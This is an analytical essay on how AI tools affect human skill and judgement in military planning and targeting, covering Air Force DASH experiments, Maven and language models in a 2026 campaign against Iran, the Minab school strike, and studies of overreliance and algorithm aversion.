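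Gaessler and Piezunka found that the same players became worse at punishing careless mistakes in tournaments. Computers make fewer such mistakes than tired or distracted people do, so training with computers gave the players less practice at this. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, the researchers recommend combining AI training with practice against people. An officer who has fought only against a program may not recognise when a real enemy has panicked.

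### Lost skills and shared ideas

Chess players still choose every move themselves in tournaments, but an officer who approves the software's plan each morning may stop planning altogether and lose the skill she needs to check it. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

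In an experiment at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some students use GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a plain chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students who never had access, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. So a planning tool should probably make the officer commit to a plan before it shows its own, even though this takes time and she'll be tempted to skip it in a crisis.

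Some loss of skill may not matter. Krakowski and colleagues found that ability at ordinary chess didn't predict success when players used engines. An army may likewise need fewer people who can calculate fuel needs by hand. But a staff that can't plan without its software has a serious problem if an enemy jams or deceives the software.

People who learn from the same machine may also start to think alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly if the writer had received ideas from a language model, but those stories also resembled one another more. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 professional Go moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that players improved most early in the game, where uncertainty is greatest, and that their moves came closer to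 the AI's suggestions. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because an opening can be new to the historical record even if everyone learned it from the same program.

Copying the strongest program is sensible in Go but riskier for an alliance. Suppose five national staffs each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a surprise attack. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵). If they all rely on one model with a wrong assumption, that figure could be as high as 20 per cent. An enemy with a copy of the model could also predict what all five will do.

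### Why strategy gives poor feedback

A Go player can use a program to see within seconds how much any move hurt her position and what would have happened after a different one. Strategists rarely get such feedback, because they have few cases to learn from, find out the results late, and cannot see what a different decision would have led to.

Suppose one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. After each has advised on five decisions, there is a 36 per cent chance that the worse adviser has been right at least as often as the better one. After fifty decisions each, the chance is about 2 per cent. Few leaders face fifty decisions about war, and by the time the results are clear, a different model may have replaced the adviser.

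Not knowing what the other plan would have done is often a bigger obstacle to learning than having to wait for results. Suppose software advises a commander to cut off supplies by blowing up a bridge rather than setting up a roadblock. If she follows the advice and the supplies stop, she'll probably trust the software more, though the roadblock might have stopped them too. If she always follows the top recommendation, she never finds out how well the lower-ranked plans would have worked. Software trained on her results lacks the same information.

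Researchers studying human-AI teams have mostly ignored learning. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 studies had conditions with such feedback.

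In those conditions, the team did better than the stronger of its two members by 0.12, on the Hedges' g scale. Without feedback, it did worse by 0.17. The difference between the two groups was 0.34, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is weak. It is stronger for systems that explained their answers:

| Conditions with AI explanations | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
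|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from results when to believe them. This is plausible, but only 24 effect sizes combine explanations with feedback, and no study in the set compared participants who were given feedback with participants who were not. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, though the direction of the result did not change when the researchers adjusted for the features Vaccaro and colleagues recorded. Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late, as it is in most strategic decisions.

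People may also learn the wrong lesson when a result comes late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six naval battles. They had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each battle lasted up to seven minutes, and the player saw the final score at the end.

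The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they waited and then sent out defenders gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive approach and delayed their attack instead. They were departing from the attack adviser's advice, although the defence adviser's was the bigger problem. Players made this change much more often after bad games than after good ones (p = 0.002).

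Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they infer it from what the players did. A simpler explanation is that people who have just lost become cautious and hold aircraft back. The experiment also can't show that delayed feedback was the cause, because no group received feedback after each decision, and a running score was on the screen throughout. Still, these players couldn't reliably find the faulty decision after seven minutes with two advisers, and the problem is much harder for a cabinet looking back on a three-year war in which it had dozens of advisers.

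### Wargames as substitute practice

Wargames and simulations make up for some of this. A staff can fight the same battle ten times in a week, see each result the same day, and go back to try the plan it rejected. Mistakes do no real harm, and the real enemy can't watch. The main shortage has been of opponents good enough to learn from. Gaessler and Piezunka mention that the Chinese military hired retired British fighter pilots to imitate the other side. AI could make such opponents plentiful. A military training expert told Gaessler and Piezunka that simulated enemies without AI each follow a simple routine, whereas enemies with AI coordinate and react to what the soldiers do.

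Practice against a simulated enemy teaches people how that enemy behaves, and the real one may be nothing like it. Suppose a threat gains 10 points if the enemy backs down and loses 30 if he fights. The threat is worth making only if he backs down more than 75 per cent of the time. If the simulated enemy backs down 90 per cent of the time, a threat gains 6 points on average, and officers will learn to threaten. If the real enemy backs down only 40 per cent of the time, the same threat loses 14 points on average. More practice makes this worse, because officers learn the simulated enemy's behaviour more precisely and become more confident in the wrong habit.

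People who run wargames can also prevent or undo surprises. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and sank much of the American fleet in a sudden attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A machine trained on the official result would have learned that the fleet survives.

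One partial remedy is to vary the opponent. Xing and colleagues' program stopped improving in the tank battle until they added opponents that fought in particular human styles. Its win rates then reached 69 per cent as Red and 85 per cent as Blue. Officers could likewise face one enemy who backs down easily, another who never does and a third who bluffs, with people playing some of them. A plan that works against all three is safer than one that beats a single program every time. But at least one of the opponents has to resemble the real enemy, and the staff may not find out whether any did until the war starts.

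## AI in military planning and targeting

American staffs used AI planning and targeting software on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. The US Air Force and Army had already tested similar tools in experiments and wargames, where they could measure how quickly the tools produced plans and, less precisely, how good the plans were. The war provides evidence about how staffs use such software when they have many targets and little time.

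### From intent to plan

A military plan starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve. In the US Army, the staff then works out what the mission requires, drafts several courses of action, plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, and compares the results. The commander chooses one or asks for changes, and the staff then writes the orders. Specialists in intelligence, logistics, law and other fields each do part of the work, so planning takes many people and a lot of time. For example, the cycle that produces each day's American air missions has for decades allowed 72 hours for deliberate planning, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET thinks AI could make such processes faster and less labour-intensive without lowering their quality.

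CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes smaller American military staffs that work with AI agents and decide in minutes instead of days. Current staffs still follow a model from Napoleon's time. CSIS wants the change not only for speed but also because it expects China to attack American headquarters with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles, and a small staff is presumably easier to move and hide.

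Software can help with every step after the first, but it needs the commander's intent in a form it can use. The Army has an experimental planning system called COA-GPT. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle. One remedy is to let officers sketch on a shared map.

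Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, worries that AI planning systems may measure the wrong things. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated their figures to please superiors, and the totals were a poor guide to the enemy's will to fight. In a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Software that scores plans by expected casualties and ground gained could repeat the mistake, because nobody has a reliable way to quantify morale or surprise.

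### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own planners in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, held in July 2025, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build software for the single task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that AI software generated options in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many as people working alone, and was about as accurate. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general involved in the experiments said that the software produced ten plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But he said some of the software's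 plans weren't viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He blamed this partly on the short development time.

Many options are useful only if someone can sort them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, according to the Department of War, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice she would look only at the first few, so she would depend heavily on how the software ranks them.

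In September 2025, DASH-3 tested whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the Air Force's results. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tool. The tools were up to 90 per cent faster. The Air Force also said they took under a minute, which would be about 95 per cent faster, so the figures are probably rounded or come from different tools.

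John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* why the comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. They had an hour, under deliberately stressful conditions, to work with unfamiliar data from about 20 pages of briefing documents, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

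The tools received the same documents, but the company behind the 97 per cent score had standardised all the data and reworked the spreadsheets and written guidance for its software. A staff with equally well-prepared data, working on familiar problems, would probably have scored above 48 per cent. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and picking the winner afterwards tends to overstate its skill, as with the 19 models in the Kickstarter tournament.

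Weather had caused trouble in DASH-2, but the organisers tested it only in a limited way because they added its effects by hand. A viable plan may still be bad if the enemy anticipates it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The results still suggest that AI can be useful for first drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. That fits the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did better at open-ended creation than at choosing from a list. But DASH-3's headline figures compare people against tools, so they don't show whether officers who start from a machine's draft produce better plans than the machine alone.

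### AI as a member of the staff

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report what happened when officers used a language model in two Army exercises in July 2025. Their article also draws on wargaming at the US Army War College. The officers used Scale AI's Donovan software, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the first exercise Wilcox and Metcalf discuss, a team on a staff course played a wargame about the Pacific. The organisers discouraged using AI at the start, and the team turned to Donovan, an AI tool, as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players noticed only after thirty minutes of play. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan anchored the team's thinking early and nearly made it lose the game.

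In the other exercise, students developed American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, and only an instructor who had watched earlier classes pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations, because it only extends patterns in its training data.

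The Taiwan case only weakly supports that conclusion. Public training text includes a great deal about Taiwan and a possible war over it, so a lack of precedent can't explain the omission. Like the students, the model may have kept to a scenario that didn't mention Taiwan. Asking it to list what the proposal left out might have been enough to bring Taiwan up. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

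The Pacific game is more worrying because a better model might not have prevented the problem. If a model is usually right, officers have even less reason to check whether the ships and ammunition in its plan exist. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they don't report how a comparable team did without AI. They recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult a model, see models fail in training, and stop using AI when they no longer understand their own plan.

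### How a target reaches approval

Targeting involves a chain of decisions. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists find a site and determine what it is, and targeting staff work out how attacking it would serve the operation. Lawyers advise whether it is a lawful military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. Some targets appear during the fighting, while others are in databases for years before they are attacked.

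The Maven Smart System, from the American data company Palantir, is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Image recognition marks possible targets, and another algorithm ranks the forces that could strike them. Users can move from a detection to an order without leaving the program.

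Language models arrived later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that by September 2026 all the US military's combatant commands, its top operational headquarters, used Maven, and that the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting.

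CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that drew on more than 2,000 people. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. The exercises are good evidence that Maven saves labour but weaker evidence that it preserves rigour, because a wrong database entry does no harm in an exercise and may never be noticed.

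### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a week, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it was using AI tools. It had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) breaks down that total by type of target.

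Accounts differ on how many targets Claude helped generate for the first day of US strikes on Iran. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, summarising a *Washington Post* report, says that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets while officers were planning the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It gives 1,000 as the number of targets American forces struck, as does The News' reprint of the report, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also cite the *Post*, but write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets, which would credit Claude with the whole first day.

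Nobody has published how many of those targets came from the software and how many were already on older lists. Other models besides Claude were involved, and Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes a June court filing in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave sworn testimony about a government version of xAI's Grok.

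Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A count that high shows that staffs relied heavily on language models, but it could come from ranking targets or summarising supply reports, and the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people worked in parallel around the clock, each target could have about 29 minutes of one person's time:

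20 × 24 hours ÷ 1,000 = 0.48 hours

If every target needed four separate checks, by an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander's deputy, allowing even about 7 minutes per check would take 40 people working 12-hour shifts. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, the 20 people on duty at any time could spend a combined 84 minutes on each target.

The figure of 20 reviewers comes from the Army exercises, because the Pentagon hasn't said how many people checked targets in Iran. The calculation also assumes that they reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes, but staffs can review fixed sites such as bases and factories long before a war. If a careful review takes four hours, 20 people working eight-hour days can review a thousand targets in 25 days.

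So an opening attack on this scale can have a proper review if leaders allow the time. Officials who took part in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg, in the article published by the Los Angeles Times, that this did not happen. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare target lists, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

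### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and some counts are higher. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

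The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the two and each had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guards facility.

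Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. The football pitch was already there in 2019, so either the images were older than reported or nobody recognised what they showed.

Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true, since the software may have worked as the contract specified while officers relied on it for a check that nobody had requested.

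No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site either. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials don't know whether one would have caught the mistake.

Extra reviewers help only if they have different information. If they all look up the same database entry, and it lists a school as "Revolutionary Guards", they will all miss the error, however long they spend.

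Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, according to Klare, officials told the *New York Times* that the error was probably human and not a result of new technology. In May it was still unclear whether AI had played any part, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. By September, officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. This is compatible with the March account, because the false information was years old and people had failed to correct it. Bloomberg's sources blame staff's trust in Maven and the speed of their work, not false information made up by a language model.

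The public record still does not show whether an algorithm or an officer moved the site onto the first-day list, whether Claude or any other language model processed the entry, or how long each reviewer looked at it. It is also unclear whether a staff without Maven would have noticed the school.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Minab school strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report, which also covers a strike that killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd, is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind the report and said that only Iran had committed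 war crimes. Senior Pentagon officials intend to hold back their own report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Agents that scan for targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The announcement stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own.

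That assurance covers the final choice, but the agents still influence it. With Maven, an analyst can ask a question and examine the result. Agents that scan constantly also select which of a thousand developments to bring to a commander's attention, and she can't correct an omission she doesn't know about. Hourly scans of the Minab database would have returned the same wrong label each time, unless someone had also instructed the agents to look for evidence against it.

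Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, arguing that language models can't do such work reliably. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it will give false answers when a task is too complex. This limits a model that answers at once. It matters less for an agent that can write out many intermediate steps or hand a calculation to ordinary software, though answering within seconds leaves less time for either.

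A defence official quoted in the same article said that many offices are building their own agents and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Agent Network is one of seven priority AI projects that were due to hold first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

### Israel, Ukraine and China

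Reliable information about other armed forces is scarcer. Israel's use of AI in Gaza is known largely through journalists. In April 2024 the online magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each name, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that pace, one person could approve 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, and at that error rate about 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

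Ukraine's forces share a digital battlefield map called Delta and use image recognition to find vehicles in drone video. Palantir also works in Ukraine, and its chief executive claimed in 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting there. Palantir has a commercial interest in that claim, which has not been independently confirmed. Gallitelli describes Ukraine and Russia as racing to speed up their targeting with AI.

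Most public evidence on China's military AI consists of research papers and official statements. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" to lead simulated campaigns but kept it in the laboratory. Such evidence shows what Chinese researchers are trying to build, but not what Chinese military staffs use.

### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

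Human staffs without such tools also make terrible errors. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the target was misidentified. Stanley told Breaking Defense that people and machines together can make fewer mistakes than either alone, with machines processing data quickly and people supplying context and legal judgement.

Minab offers some support for this, because software might catch that kind of mistake. A program could compare each target's label with recent satellite images and with notes in other databases, without getting tired. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found anomalies, but gave no figures for how many errors it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. It is still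 a sensible use of the technology.

Critics reply that armed forces use the time they save to strike more targets. CSIS estimates that 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Suppose a staff used to strike 100 targets a day and got two of them wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. If it now strikes 1,000 a day with an error rate of 1 per cent, it gets ten wrong, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. To keep the number at two, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent.

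A defender of the tools could answer that the total over the whole war matters more than the daily rate. If a rapid campaign destroys an enemy's missiles before launch or ends the war sooner, fewer people may die. Klare reports that American officials claim speed stopped Iran from rebuilding its forces. But 13,000 targets in 38 days doesn't suggest that faster strikes reduced the number needed.

Retired General Erik Kurilla, who led Central Command before the war, said in remarks reported by Lyngaas that a shortage of analysed data used to limit the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Software has largely removed that limit, so more now depends on the people who review and approve targets. To maintain its standards, an army would need to hire more of these people, or at least keep the ones it had. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become a formality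 because people rely on the machine's output. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about what AI did in Iran have distracted people from how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed.

Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release but hasn't expanded its capacity to test them. Officers would also have to learn each new model's weaknesses.

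Error rates per strike, before and after Maven, would help settle the dispute. Al-Monitor asked the Pentagon and Palantir how Maven had performed in the war, and both declined to comment.

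## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Officials partly blamed the Minab strike on overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The tendency to overrely on machines is called automation bias, and the tendency to underrely on them is called algorithm aversion. The same officer can show both tendencies, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

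### Why measuring trust is not enough

Suppose three officers each see the same 100 software recommendations, which label vehicles as military or civilian, and 80 of the labels are right. An officer who rejects a label chooses the other one, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong label.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 76 | 60 | 80 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 4 | 20 | 0 |
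| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice accepted | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Final answers right | 92 | 60 | 80 |

Officers A and B accept the software's advice equally often and might give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust. But A rejects most of the wrong advice and B rejects none of it, so A is right 92 times and B only 60. Officer C trusts the software completely and still does better than B. An army can tell these officers apart only if it knows which recommendations were right, and in war it often never finds out.

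The table also leaves out one kind of overreliance, which involves no advice. An officer may fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Researchers call this an error of omission, and they call following wrong advice an error of commission.

### Causes of overreliance

Checking advice takes effort, so people do less of it when they have too much else to do. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review how human-AI teams fail in several professions. They warn that AI agents can add to the workload by producing too many plausible options.

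Under time pressure, the form of the advice also affects whether people rely on it too much. In *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. They report that some kinds of AI assistance save time but increase overreliance, while others reduce overreliance but take more time.

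People also tend to judge whether someone knows a subject by how fluently they talk about it. This works fairly well with colleagues, who usually hesitate when they are unsure. But a language model's answer that a bridge will carry a 60-tonne tank can sound equally confident whether the figure comes from an engineer's report or has no basis. Ahmed and colleagues think that fluent, confident output creates an illusion of correctness, which leads people to settle on a flawed conclusion too early. Their review doesn't measure the size of this effect.

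A good record can also make people less careful. If software is right 99 per cent of the time, an officer who checks 20 recommendations a day will meet a mistake about once every five days, and she learns that checking nearly always finds nothing wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves and makes fewer errors, people may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

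Organisations can turn this habit into standard practice. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them to both human and machine failures, including errors in automated identification and an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

Finally, following the software may be safer for an officer's career than overruling it. Suppose she has evidence that a recommendation has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. If wrongly following it and wrongly overruling it would do equal harm, she should overrule it. But if she expects 3 units of blame for wrongly following it and 10 for wrongly overruling it, her expected blame is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units if she follows it and 0.4 × 10 = 4 units if she overrules it. To protect herself, she would follow the recommendation unless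 its chance of being wrong were above 77 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This would make people more likely to accept a recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects, because letting it stand feels like doing nothing. If an officer has to order a strike herself, following the software means acting, so the same research suggests she might hesitate.

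### Causes of underreliance

According to Ahmed and colleagues, people may reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten recommendations (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so an officer who gives up at the first mistake will often abandon good software early. People who have dismissed dozens of false alarms can also start to dismiss real ones, so a heavy workload can cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

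People also know their own reasons better than they know the basis for the software's advice. Those who think they are good at a task are less willing to take advice on it. Others reject the advice on principle, because they believe no machine should help choose whom to kill. More accurate software wouldn't change their minds, and calling their refusal a bias would be misleading.

Underreliance can be as deadly as overreliance. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew substituted their own judgement. The US Navy's investigation suggests that the crew may have misread the system under stress rather than distrusted it, since crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards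 them when Aegis data showed it climbing.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

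After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners rely on it too much, and people with more knowledge strike a better balance.

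The switching rate alone can't establish this because it combines right and wrong advice, which is also why Officers A and B looked alike. A fall to 16 per cent could mean less overreliance or more underreliance. More helpfully, a further analysis found that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. However, only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the result is uncertain at the top of the AI background scale.

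Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how thoroughly the algorithm had supposedly been tested.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate overreliance from underreliance, they looked only at trials where AI advice contradicted the person's first answer. These trials came from the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves.

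| Share of these trials | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets' lower rate of overreliance is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the two groups were about equally prone to underreliance. After allowing for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

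Rejecting right advice was by far the more common mistake. If the advice was right in about half of these trials, both groups rejected right advice roughly nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect people's confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI.

The cadets may have avoided overreliance partly by being more stubborn, since someone who never changed her answer would get a perfect score on that measure. The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets against 23 for the public and 6.5 against 11.6, and in both the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often. But the cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser, human or AI, was said to be. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public switched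 at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it. But the cadets were also mostly men at a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022. AI background also didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for who was a cadet, which is some evidence against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

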